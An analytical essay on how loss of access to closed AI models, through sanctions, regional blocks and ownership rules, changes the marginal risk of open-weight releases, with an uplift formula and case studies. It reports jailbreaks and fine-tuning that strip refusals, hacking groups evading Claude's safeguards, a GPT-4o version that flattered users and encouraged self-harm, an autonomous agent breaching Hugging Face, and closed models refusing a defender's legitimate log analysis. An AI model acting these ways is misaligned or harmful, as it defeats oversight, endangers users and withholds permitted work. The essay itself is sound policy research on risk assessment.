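# How loss of access to closed AI models changes the marginal risk of open-weight releases for sanctioned and state actors

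## What is an open-weight release compared with when its risk is judged?

An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training and uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Users can reach a closed model only through its provider's app, programming interface (API) or cloud partners. Anthropic's Claude models and the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT are closed.

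Publishing a model's weights gives a useful tool to researchers and small companies, but also to criminals and hostile governments. To judge the risk of misuse, analysts usually ask what the release would add to the tools attackers already have. That addition is the release's marginal risk, and the tools an attacker is assumed to have anyway are the baseline. The risk estimate depends heavily on the baseline because it often includes closed models, which some attackers cannot use.

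The split between open and closed is a simplification. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped prepare, describes seven levels of access, from models that a company keeps for itself to models released with all their data and code. For misuse, the important distinction is whether the weights can be downloaded. Many developers publish the weights but withhold the training code and data, so "open-weight" describes most downloadable models more accurately than "open source".

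### What a provider controls, and what it gives up

A closed model runs on computers that its provider controls or supervises. The provider trains the model to refuse harmful requests and can add filters that screen inputs and outputs. It can also check who its customers are, watch for misuse and enforce its rules (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*), and it can block an API user at any time (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Release*). For example, one kind of experimental malware contacts an AI service while it runs to generate code that evades antivirus software. According to Bengio and colleagues, this malware is easy to disrupt because it stops working once the provider suspends the attacker's account.

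A provider can also withdraw a version of a closed model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. Casper and colleagues counted more than 3 million downloads of that model a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

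The controls on closed models are imperfect. Users can word prompts to get answers the models would normally refuse to give, and some customers have weakened a model's safeguards through the provider's fine-tuning service, which trains the model further on the customer's own data. With open weights, though, an attacker has no provider to get past. Anyone who has the weights can turn off the filters, fine-tune the model to stop refusing requests, and pass the altered copy on to people who could not have altered it themselves.

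*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) lists five properties that distinguish open models: broader access, easier customisation, the ability to run the model on one's own machines, the developer's inability to withdraw it, and the developer's inability to monitor its use. A company that hosts an open model for others could still monitor its own customers, since it knows which model it is running. Limits on who may have the weights are less reliable. Meta released its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, and the weights soon leaked online.

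### Where the idea of marginal risk comes from

Most later work uses a framework that originated in the same paper by Kapoor and colleagues. They defined marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond closed models or older technologies such as web search. An overlapping group of researchers had already proposed this comparison in a policy brief, *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI.

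The framework was a response to a debate in which people talked past each other. Some researchers had shown that open language models could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. Others replied that the same information was on the public internet. Both statements were true, and neither settled whether the models made an attack more likely. Kapoor and colleagues therefore proposed six steps for analysing any one kind of misuse:

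1. **Threat identification.** The analyst names the misuse, describes how an attacker would carry it out, and says who the attackers are and what resources they have. A lone hacker and a state-sponsored group are likely to use different methods.
2. **Existing risk.** The analyst estimates how much of this harm society already faces without open models.
3. **Existing defences.** These include technical measures, such as spam filters, and laws.
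4. **Evidence of marginal risk.** Against the background of steps 2 and 3, the analyst asks what open models add.
5. **Ease of defence.** Defenders can adapt, sometimes by using open models themselves.
6. **Uncertainty and assumptions.** The analyst states them openly.

This procedure counts existing tools as part of the existing risk in step 2 and compares the new model with them in step 4. An open model that repeats what is on Wikipedia therefore adds nothing at step 4. An analyst may also compare an open release with a hypothetical one, such as offering the same model through an API, but must then examine how good the API's safeguards are rather than assume that closed means safe.

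Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. They also assessed two cases themselves. They found considerable marginal risk for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models let people with little skill do what had once taken skill with photo-editing software. They found low marginal risk for automated searches for software flaws, partly because attackers already had good tools for the job. They made this second assessment in early 2024, and Bengio and colleagues report that an AI system in a US government competition has since found, without human help, 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software.

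In the software case, Kapoor and colleagues list individual hackers, small groups and state-sponsored attackers as the threat, and they note that the existing risk depends heavily on an attacker's resources. But they give a single verdict for all three and don't count access to a closed model among those resources. An analyst could give a separate verdict for each, or count that access at step 1, without changing the framework's six steps.

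### How the US government took it up

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, also used marginal risk as the basis for its 2024 report on open weights, which a 2023 presidential order had required. Commenters, including Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla and several civil-society groups, generally agreed with the approach.

NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions. The risk had to be greater for powerful models with public weights than for similar models without them. It had to be greater than the risk from smaller AI models and from other technology, such as search engines. And it had to come from future releases and add to the risk from models whose weights were already public, since no policy can recall those.

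NTIA considered marginal risk to avoid restricting open models more tightly than alternatives with a similar balance of risk and benefit. It also warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model, a caveat that people who cite the marginal-risk argument sometimes leave out. NTIA noted that most research examines models that are already out, so evidence that would justify withholding a model's weights may arrive only after their release.

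All three conditions compare one technology with another. The first, for instance, excludes any risk that arises "equally" from open and closed models. None of the conditions depends on whether a given attacker can use the closed model.

### Which baseline?

People who accept the method still disagree about what to compare with. Bengio and colleagues say that estimating how a release affects risk is complex and depends on context. Drawing on their report, Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that such comparisons need shared baselines, which are often hard to establish, since a baseline describes a world in which the release did not happen.

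Developers compare new models with different baselines. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists human performance, earlier states of the world, a company's own previous model and competitors' models. If the baseline moves with the market, and each developer shows only that its new model is not much riskier than the last one available, every release can pass while the total risk climbs. Bengio and colleagues make the same point about successive open releases.

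Research on biological weapons often uses a fixed baseline instead. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses the chance that an attack would have succeeded before generative AI was available, and calls estimating it "fundamentally counterfactual" because there have been so few deliberate biological attacks. Experiments can fill part of the gap. In one by the research organisation RAND, some participants planned an attack with the help of a language model and others had only the internet. The two groups' plans did not differ in viability by a statistically significant margin, though newer models have helped more in similar trials. This kind of experiment measures what a model adds for someone who has no model at all, whereas a comparison with ChatGPT measures what a new model adds for someone who already has ChatGPT. Each baseline therefore assumes a certain level of access, even when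 the analyst has no particular person in mind.

### The assumption inside "a closed model already does this"

The most common argument for the safety of an open release is that closed models can already do the same things. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that an open model adds minimal risk if it only repeats capabilities that are "already cheap and accessible elsewhere". The framework, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, scales precautions by the model's distance from the best closed models. It calls for the most intensive testing when a release surpasses those models, and lighter measures when it is well below them.

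An open-weight release should be compared with what is already accessible to the person who might do the harm. A closed model lowers the marginal risk of an open one only for people who can use the closed model.

Suppose two equally skilled programmers want to break into a company's network. One has an account with a leading closed model. The other lives in a country the provider does not serve and cannot get around the block. A developer then publishes the weights of a model as capable as the closed one. The account holder gains a model that no provider monitors and that will not refuse once its safeguards are stripped out. How much this helps depends on how well the closed model's safeguards worked. The barred programmer gains all of this, plus the capability itself, which the account holder already had. Including the closed model in the baseline is therefore correct for the account holder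 but understates what the release does for the barred programmer.

Likewise, a release well below the closed frontier may be of no interest to the account holder but still be the best model the barred programmer has ever been able to run.

The example is simplified. A barred person may borrow, buy or steal an account, and if that is easy, the difference between the two programmers nearly disappears. It also shrinks if an earlier open model was almost as good. Someone who can download a large model's weights may still be unable to use them, because running the model requires expensive hardware. Solaiman and colleagues draw this distinction between what is available and what a given person can access, and it applies to the baseline as much as to the release. Evidence is needed to determine the size of the effect, which could be small, but the example does show that one baseline cannot be right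 for everyone.

Tse and colleagues observe that an open release reaches every kind of actor at once, with no way to exclude some of them. They sort those actors by skill and resources. Whether an actor could already use a closed model is a separate question, and even a highly skilled team may well have lacked that access.

### Sanctioned, excluded by region, or tied to a state

A barred actor here means anyone whom a provider's rules or the law exclude from a closed model, even if they still manage to use it. Writers on this subject regularly discuss three groups and often treat them as one.

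Sanctioned actors are people, companies or state bodies that a government has named in law, usually on a published list, and that businesses under its authority may not freely deal with. Residents of unsupported regions live where a provider does not offer its service. Nobody has named them individually, and most of them want a closed model for the same homework and office work as everyone else. State-linked actors are groups, often hacking units or propaganda operations, that a provider or government ties to a state with varying confidence.

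A sanctioned hacking unit that works for its government from an unsupported country belongs to all three categories. A student in the same city belongs only to the second. A sanctioned businessman may live in a country that every provider serves and have nothing to do with hacking. A contractor for a foreign intelligence service, living abroad under an ordinary name, may remain a paying customer until someone identifies the employer.

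These differences affect the risk estimate. An open release mostly benefits the student, and counting everyone behind a regional block as a potential attacker would greatly overstate the danger. State-linked groups can do much more harm, but they don't necessarily lack access to closed models. AI companies' security reports, which Bengio and colleagues summarise, describe such groups using the companies' systems to analyse known software flaws and write code for hacking tools.

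## Why can one release add more risk through some actors than through others?

An open-weight release can help a programmer who is barred from closed models more than an equally skilled programmer who has an account. The difference depends on how good the barred programmer's other tools are and how much the closed model actually helps the account holder. An analyst can use a simple formula to vary these factors one at a time and see which matter.

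An actor's uplift from a release is how much adding the new model to its present tools raises its chance of success. If a group has a 20% chance of breaking into a network today and would have a 30% chance after downloading the new model, its uplift is 10 percentage points.

Published work uses the same subtraction with other baselines. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) compares the risk with an AI assistant to the risk without one. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) measures what a strong closed model adds for an attacker who already has a weak open-weight one. Assessing an open release requires the reverse comparison, which measures what a new open-weight model adds for an attacker who may or may not have a closed one.

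### A formula for one actor

Suppose that an actor uses only the best tool it has for a task. Its chance of success then depends on five quantities:

- *m* is its chance with the newly released model.
- *c* is its chance with the closed model, after allowing for the requests that model refuses.
- *o* is its chance with the best earlier open-weight model.
- *d* is its chance with a model of its own, and is zero if it has none.
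- *q* is its usable access, the share of the time it holds a working route to the closed model.

While the actor has a route to the closed model, its baseline is the largest of *c*, *o* and *d*. The rest of the time, its baseline is the larger of *o* and *d*. The release helps only by the amount that *m* exceeds the baseline, and it can't do worse than zero, because an actor can ignore a tool that is no better than what it has. Weighting the two situations by how often they occur gives:

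*uplift = q × max(0, m − max(c, o, d)) + (1 − q) × max(0, m − max(o, d))*

Each of *m*, *c*, *o* and *d* is one actor's chance of success at one task, not a benchmark score. Two actors with identical weights can have different values of *m*. Brown and colleagues imagine an attacker whose ordinary processor produces about one token (a word or part of a word) per second, while a provider's hardware runs the same model at 100 tokens per second. An automated attack that uses the provider's service could try a hundred times as much in an hour. The provider may also have connected the model to search tools or private data. So *c* can be higher than *m* even when the open and closed models are identical. An actor that can't run the release at all has an *m* of zero.

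Refusals lower *c* but needn't lower *m*. OpenAI tested this on gpt-oss-120b before releasing it (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). After further training that rewarded the model for complying, it refused almost no unsafe requests and did about as well as before on a general science benchmark.

### A worked example

This example uses invented values of 0.30 for *m*, 0.35 for *c*, 0.20 for *o* and zero for *d*. An actor with full access to the closed model gains nothing from the release, because it already has something better. An actor with no access gains 0.10, the difference between 0.20 and 0.30. An actor that has access 60% of the time gains 0.10 during the other 40%, for an average gain of 0.04.

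The table changes one number at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change to the example | Full access (q = 1) | Access 60% of the time (q = 0.6) | No access (q = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Refusals cut *c* to 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Refusals cut *c* to 0.20 or lower | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| The earlier open model is better (*o* = 0.28) | 0 | 0.008 | 0.02 |
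| The release beats the closed model (*m* = 0.45) | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| The actor has its own model (*d* = 0.32) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Losing access to the closed model raises an actor's uplift from the release only if the closed model was its best tool and the release is better than its substitute, the best other model it can run or reach. When both are true, a fully barred actor's uplift exceeds that of an actor with full access by the smaller of *m* and *c*, minus the larger of *o* and *d*. In the unchanged example, that difference is 0.30 − 0.20, or 0.10.

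The gap remains even when a release overtakes the closed models. With *m* at 0.45, every actor gains, and the barred actor gains most. A better earlier open model would nearly eliminate the gap. If the barred actor could already reach 0.28 with a model it downloaded last year, the new release adds only 0.02, however strictly the closed provider enforces its rules.

Barring an actor can still reduce risk even when a release gives that actor a high uplift. In the unchanged example, the bar lowers the actor's chance of success from 0.35 to 0.20, and the release raises it to 0.30. The release undoes two-thirds of the bar's effect, but the barred actor is still less likely to succeed than the account holder.

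### A real comparison with the same pattern

OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b come close to a real version of the example. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, simulating an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They then compared the fine-tuned model with OpenAI's closed model o3 and three open-weight models from Chinese developers.

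On OpenAI's biology tests, the fine-tuned model scored one point above o3 on one benchmark and below it on the others. On tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with web browsing. An attacker with unrestricted use of o3 would therefore have gained almost nothing from the release, while one who had only open models would have gained a little. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability, and OpenAI published the weights.

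Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open models in their comparison, so they probably underestimated *o* and overstated the small gain for barred actors, who lack o3. They also used a version of o3 that does not refuse. This is a sensible way to estimate the most an account holder could already do, but it sets *c* at its highest possible value. An account holder who kept running into refusals would have had more to gain from gpt-oss than the comparison suggests.

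### How refusals narrow the gap

The more reliably a closed model refuses to help attackers, the less it matters whether an attacker has access to it. If the model never gives an attacker any useful help, having an account doesn't change the attacker's baseline, and the open-weight release adds as much for the account holder as for anyone else. A developer therefore can't fully rely on two common reassurances at once, that closed models already have a dangerous capability and that their safeguards keep attackers from using it, because a closed model belongs in the attacker's baseline only to the extent that its safeguards fail.

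How much refusals lower *c* depends on the model and on who is asking. Brown and colleagues put together 50 difficult multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. Asked directly, OpenAI's GPT-5 answered about 1% correctly, because it refused nearly all of them, while the older o3-mini answered 78% correctly. The most effective technique they tried for getting past refusals raised GPT-5's score to about 51%. On these questions, GPT-5 was therefore much more useful to someone who knew how to get past its refusals than to someone who asked directly.

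Discussions on cybercrime forums suggest that safeguards on AI models make large-scale misuse harder for novices. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), which reaches this conclusion, analyses nearly 98,000 AI-related threads started between November 2022 and December 2025, of which the researchers read about 3,200 closely. From late 2024, forum users complained that methods for getting past refusals were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. They began sharing methods for open models that run offline, which no provider can patch, but found these models weaker, slower and demanding to run.

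More experienced attackers seem to have less trouble. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026) summarises a WIRED article about findings by the security company CrowdStrike. Between May and August 2026, four groups used versions of Claude and of DeepSeek's open-weight models in attacks, and all of them got around the models' safeguards, often by presenting the work as authorised security testing. One group compromised at least 15 organisations. This is a second-hand account of four groups that CrowdStrike could study because they had left their servers open to the internet, so it is weak evidence of how often such attempts fail.

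If this pattern holds more widely, exclusion from closed models matters most for skilled actors. A novice gets little harmful help from a well-guarded closed model, so they lose little by being barred from it. A skilled team can get much more out of the same model, so it loses more if the bar holds and regains more from an open release. But skilled teams are also the most likely to get around the bar or have another model to use instead.

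### Actors who already have a substitute

A state whose own model is already adequate for a task gains nothing for that task from a weaker open-weight release, whether or not it can access the closed model. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, considers a government adversary that has developed or stolen an adequate substitute, or downloaded one released abroad. Withholding a new model then leaves that government's abilities unchanged and deprives defenders of a tool. Commey argues that withholding can still be justified, but only if the misuse by others that it prevents, together with the lasting harm of a release that can't be recalled, outweighs what defenders lose.

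Commey's model of release is the published model closest to the formula above. It estimates an actor's gain from a release by multiplying the released model's usefulness to that actor by the chance that the actor would otherwise still lack an adequate substitute on a given date. Each actor finds substitutes at its own steady rate, λ per year, so the chance that it still has none after *t* years is e^(−λt).

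In one of Commey's illustrations, an adversary finds substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders find them at 1.5 a year. After one year, the adversary has an 82% chance of still lacking a substitute, and the defenders have a 22% chance. If the model is equally useful to both, the adversary gains about 3.7 times as much from its release as the defenders do. In another illustration, the adversary finds substitutes four times as fast as the defenders but still gains slightly more from the release, because the model is five times as useful to it. Like the numbers in the table, these are assumptions chosen to show how the calculation behaves, and no one has measured the rates.

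Commey's model treats a substitute as either adequate or not, while the formula above allows for one that is nearly as good. Commey also accounts for time: the barred actor's gain of 0.10 lasts only until it would have found a comparable AI model elsewhere, which could be within months for a well-funded hacking unit.

The same reasoning applies to people who are not barred from closed models. Commey separates sophisticated adversaries, who look for substitutes, from opportunistic ones, who use whatever is easy to get. Opportunists have almost no chance of finding a substitute by themselves, so a release gives them nearly its full value. A casual offender in a country that every provider serves could in principle gain more from a release than a sanctioned intelligence agency with a good model of its own.

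### When models work better together

In the formula, open and closed models are substitutes, so an actor uses only one. They may instead be complements, each contributing something the other can't or won't. Brown and colleagues expect attackers to have both weaker open-weight models without safeguards and stronger closed models with them, because open models have trailed closed ones and anyone with modest resources can remove an open model's safeguards. The four groups that CrowdStrike studied had both kinds, but this does not prove that any group combined them on one task.

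*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) reports that attackers who combined several models could complete harmful tasks far more often than with any one of those models alone.

Combining the closed model with the new release can reverse the order of the two actors. If the two models together reach 0.50 in the invented example, the admitted actor goes from 0.35 to 0.50, a gain of 0.15. The barred actor can't combine them, so it still goes from 0.20 to 0.30, a gain of 0.10. The release now adds more risk through the actor who has an account. If the bar is weaker, the release therefore adds more risk, not less. An actor with access 60% of the time gains 0.13.

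The reversal depends on how much better the closed model works with the new open model than with the older one the admitted actor could already use. The example assumes that combining the closed model with the older open one does no better than the closed model alone. If that combination already reached 0.45, the release would add only 0.05 for the admitted actor, and the barred actor would again gain more.

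Some of Brown and colleagues' results bear on this question, although they designed their experiment for another purpose. On their biology questions, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B alone scored roughly 25%, about the same as random guessing, while the larger Qwen2.5-72B alone scored 68%. Combined with Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Pro, the small model reached 82% and the large one 88%. Switching to the larger open model therefore added about 6 points for someone with Gemini and about 40 points for someone using the open model alone. For someone with GPT-5 instead of Gemini, the switch added about 27 points.

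In both cases the person without a closed model gained more, as the best-tool formula would predict, even though the open and closed models clearly helped each other. The comparison is rough because the researchers chose questions that the small model got wrong, which exaggerates the improvement for someone using it alone, and because they set up the small and large models somewhat differently. Still, it is a reason not to assume that account holders gain more when the models complement each other. An analyst would need to test the new model and the old one, each with and without a closed model.

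### The value of unmonitored use

An account holder may want an open model even when the closed one is better, because no provider monitors how the open model is used. Tse and colleagues also point out that an open model's developer can't trace a particular misuse to its source.

The formula can include part of this advantage. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the provider notices an operation and stops it before it succeeds. The closed model's value to the attacker then falls from 0.35 to 0.28, below the release's 0.30, so an actor with full access gains 0.02 from the release instead of nothing. With these numbers, the release benefits such an actor whenever the chance of interruption is above about 14%.

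Fear of detection can have a larger effect than detection itself. An actor who never dares to use an account for sensitive work gains the full 0.10 from the release, just as a barred actor does. An intelligence service might also accept a lower chance of success to hide its targets and methods from a foreign company. The formula leaves out that preference because it measures only whether the operation succeeds.

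It is hard to tell how much attackers care about secrecy. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* quotes an early-2023 forum advertisement for an unrestricted chatbot that promised buyers no one could trace them, but reports little sign that people got much practical use out of such products. The groups in the CrowdStrike case used Claude heavily, even though Anthropic might notice, and exposed themselves by leaving their own servers open. Running a model privately hides an operation from the provider, but does not prevent exposure through mistakes like open servers.

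Clearer evidence comes from defenders. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. According to Commey's summary, the company's security team first tried to analyse the attack with commercial closed models, which refused because the logs contained real attack commands. The team then used the open-weight GLM 5.2 on its own machines to work through more than 17,000 recorded events, which also kept the material away from any outside provider. Hugging Face still needed an open model even though it was free to use closed ones, and an attacker with an account could have the same two reasons to use one, avoiding refusals and keeping material private.

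Unmonitored use also leaves other people worse off, even if the attacker's chance of success is unchanged. When an attacker moves from a provider's hosted model to a local one, the provider can no longer warn the victims or report the method.

### Cost, delay and scale

The formula assumes that every tool is free and instantly available. But getting past a closed model's refusals takes time, and *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* notes that users might spend more time on this than the model would save them. The closed model is then no help to the attacker, even though it would eventually have given the answer. Open models also take resources to run, mostly hardware and skill.

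Price can matter more than quality when an attacker can try repeatedly. Commey cites estimates by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, that one long simulated cyberattack costs about $85 at advertised prices with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro. In the invented example, one attempt with the closed model succeeds 35% of the time. With three attempts using the release, at 30% each, at least one would succeed about 66% of the time if the attempts were independent. An actor with full access might then prefer the cheaper open model, even though the formula gives that actor zero uplift.

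Interruptions in access also affect some operations more than others. An actor that can reach the closed model 60% of the time may lose almost nothing if its task takes an afternoon and can wait until next week. If the task needs a month of unbroken work, the same actor may be unable to use the closed model at all, and the release is worth closer to 0.10 than 0.04.

The formula's largest omission for state-linked actors is probably scale. Wallace and colleagues expect most catastrophic harm from AI in cybersecurity to come from advanced attackers who use it to remove bottlenecks and expand their operations. Under the formula, a hacking team that would get into a given network anyway has almost no uplift. But if the release lets that team attack ten networks in the time it used to spend on one, the harm could still be several times greater.

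## Which actors are barred from closed models, and by what rules?

US law forbids American companies to serve certain people and places, and each provider of closed models adds its own rules about customers' country, ownership or identity. Providers offer a few of the strongest models only to customers they have chosen. A person can meet one provider's rules and break another's, so "barred" usually means barred from particular models rather than all of them.

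### Sanctions law

The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury, keeps the US list of sanctioned actors. The ban on dealing with them covers services as well as goods, so a US provider needs a licence to give anyone on the list a chatbot account. The ban also covers unlisted companies in which listed parties together own 50% or more. Broader embargoes cover most dealings with Cuba, Iran and North Korea, and with Crimea and the occupied parts of Donetsk and Luhansk in Ukraine. OFAC allows some exceptions, such as certain services that help ordinary Iranians communicate online.

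Providers write these duties into their contracts. OpenAI's terms of use require users to comply with trade and export controls, according to ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026), an entry in an archive of companies' terms.

To enforce the law, a provider has to recognise a sanctioned customer by name or location. Name screening works only if the provider knows the customer's real name, and a free account may reveal very little. A front company's name won't match the sanctions list, even when the law covers the company. A government can't list a hacking unit until it has worked out who is in it.

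Sanctions law does not cover most people in regions where AI companies block access. The US has sanctioned many Chinese and Russian companies and restricts some services to Russia, but it has no general embargo on either country. A student in Shanghai is therefore not a sanctioned person, and OpenAI refuses them an account under its own policy, not because US law requires it.

### Lists of supported countries

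OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each publish a list of the countries where they offer their services, and the lists differ. The table below compares the countries that OpenAI and Google listed for their APIs in June 2026 with the gaps in Anthropic's list that the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *美国公司禁止俄中等国公司使用Claude* (2026).

| Country | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Syria, Cuba | Not supported | Not supported | Not supported |
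| Venezuela | Not supported | Supported | Not supported |
| Afghanistan, Myanmar | Supported | Not supported | Not supported |
| Yemen | Supported | Supported | Not supported |

AI companies' lists of supported countries don't simply follow sanctions law. The US ended its general sanctions programme on Syria in mid-2025, but a year later neither OpenAI nor Google had added the country.

A risk estimate depends on whether an actor can reach any good closed model. Someone in Yemen can't use Claude but can use OpenAI's models, so treating that person as fully barred would overstate what an open-weight release adds. Someone in Iran or North Korea can't use Claude, OpenAI's models or Gemini. Google suggests that developers outside the countries on its API list try the same models through Vertex AI, its cloud service for businesses, which has its own terms. The API list therefore doesn't cover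 everyone who can use Gemini.

Users are normally barred because of their location. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, the company may block or suspend the accounts of people who use its services from an unsupported country or offer others access there. OpenAI also blocks customers whose payment method comes from outside its supported countries, so a Russian living in Berlin who pays with a Russian bank card could be blocked despite living in a supported country.

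These checks also affect travellers. OpenAI warns customers from supported countries that they may have trouble logging in while abroad, and that the problem can continue after they return home. It advises them to clear their browser's cookies and stored data.

A country can be missing from a provider's list of supported countries for some time before the provider blocks users there. In mid-2024 OpenAI told users in China that they would lose API access on July 9. *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that OpenAI had apparently been answering API requests from China and other unsupported countries until then. An analyst who had read only the list would have concluded that those users had no access, when many of them did.

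Even a well-enforced country list misses people in permitted countries who work for an excluded government or company. It also misses users who hide their location, for example with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through another country.

### Ownership and employment

Anthropic tried to close part of this gap in September 2025. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), it said that firms from restricted regions were still using its services, partly through subsidiaries in other countries. It therefore barred organisations whose ownership puts them under the control of an unsupported jurisdiction, wherever they operate. This includes any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions.

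A software firm in Singapore that is 60% owned by a Beijing company can't use Claude, even if all its staff and computers are in Singapore. If the Beijing company cut its stake to 40%, the firm would fall below the stated threshold. It might still be excluded, because Anthropic gives majority ownership as one case of control, not the whole definition.

Anthropic's threshold resembles OFAC's, but it applies to owners based on where they are headquartered rather than whether they are on OFAC's list. Anthropic's rule therefore bars a Chinese-owned furniture maker in Vietnam as well as a front company for Chinese intelligence. Anthropic's reason is that governments such as China's can legally compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, even if the people running them object. It also worried that these companies could train competing models on Claude's outputs, a technique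 called distillation.

The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea* reports that the rule was expected to cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and that an Anthropic executive expected some of the business to go to competitors. The rule might affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, among others. It also applies to customers who reach Claude through another company's cloud service, which would otherwise have been an easy way around it.

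The Decoder described this as the first such policy from a major US AI company. OpenAI's and Google's country pages contain no comparable ownership test, although their full contracts may set other conditions. Going by those pages alone, the Singapore firm in the example would lose access to Claude but could still use OpenAI's and Google's models.

In November 2026 several Russian outlets reported that Anthropic was tightening its rules again. *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026), in the Russian business newspaper Kommersant, reported that organisations under Russian control would lose access on November 12, including through cloud platforms. The independent Russian outlet Meduza disagreed in *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026), having compared the May and November versions of Anthropic's supported-regions page and found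 them identical.

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) supports Meduza's reading, since it describes most of the changes that took effect that day as clarifications of existing rules. According to Meduza, the regional rules exclude:

- people who are physically in an unsupported region;
- companies registered in an unsupported region, and their employees, even those working in a supported one;
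- companies in which people or organisations from unsupported regions hold a controlling stake, directly or indirectly.

The rule on employees goes further than a country list. It bars a Russian engineer who works from Lisbon for a Moscow company, but not a Russian neighbour who works for a Portuguese company. Their internet connections could look the same, so Anthropic would have to learn who employs them to tell them apart.

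Anthropic's contracts give it some help in enforcing the rule. Its *Commercial Terms* bind business customers and their users to the supported-regions policy, and its *K12 Terms* for schools require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests to verify their identity and use of the service. But a dishonest customer can still conceal an owner or employer. The rule also doesn't cover a foreign government's independent contractor who works through a locally owned company, unless Anthropic can show that the government controls the company.

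A different set of rules covers what users do with the model. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) applies to all users, including customers of cloud providers and authorised resellers, and one section bans fake accounts and other deceptive campaigns. These bans also apply to a propaganda office in a supported country, but the office can be a customer until Anthropic suspects it of misuse and so has grounds to close its account.

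### Identity checks

In a know-your-customer check, a provider verifies who a customer is, where it is and who owns it. Banks have long done this. Anthropic began introducing a limited version for Claude in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access*.

Anthropic asks only some Claude users to verify their identity. EconoTimes reports that accessing Claude from an unsupported region or reselling it without authorisation can trigger a check. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) adds that Anthropic may ask for identification for access to particular capabilities, or as part of routine safety and compliance work.

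Users submit a physical government-issued ID, such as a passport or driving licence, and sometimes a live selfie to Persona, an outside company that collects and stores the documents. Anthropic rejects photocopies, screenshots, digital licences and temporary paper documents. These requirements make it harder to pass with a stolen passport image, but they also exclude some honest people whose only valid document is temporary or digital.

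The identity check is poorly suited to enforcing Anthropic's regional rules, because a passport shows citizenship, while the rules depend on location, employment and ownership. A passport doesn't show whether a Russian citizen lives in Moscow or Wellington, or whether a Portuguese citizen works for a company in Moscow. A foreign intelligence service could also recruit someone with an acceptable passport. The check is probably most useful against people who would otherwise open many accounts under invented names, since each account would then need a real person and a real document.

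### What the checks cost legitimate users

In October 2026 users began complaining that Anthropic had closed their accounts as soon as they submitted Russian passports. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes a Russian citizen who used Claude for work while living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, a supported country. Anthropic blocked the account two days after charging the user for a subscription, and gave no explanation. Russians in Georgia and Armenia reported similar experiences.

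One user published a message in which Anthropic's security team cited "a large number of signals" that the account had violated the usage policy, but did not identify the violation. Another user appealed without success.

Holders of Chinese passports report mixed results from identity checks. According to EconoTimes, one customer on an expensive subscription said they passed the check but later lost access. Another passed on October 31, then lost the account after a second review on November 12. Others kept using Claude after showing Chinese passports. New requests for identification also appeared around November 11, so Anthropic may have been enforcing its rules more actively then, though the rules had not changed.

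Meduza notes that Anthropic's published policy does not exclude anyone for their nationality. The company had not commented on the complaints when Meduza reported them in late October, and by November 12 it had published no figures for identity checks or account closures. Tech Times UK found no independently verified evidence that nationality alone caused the bans.

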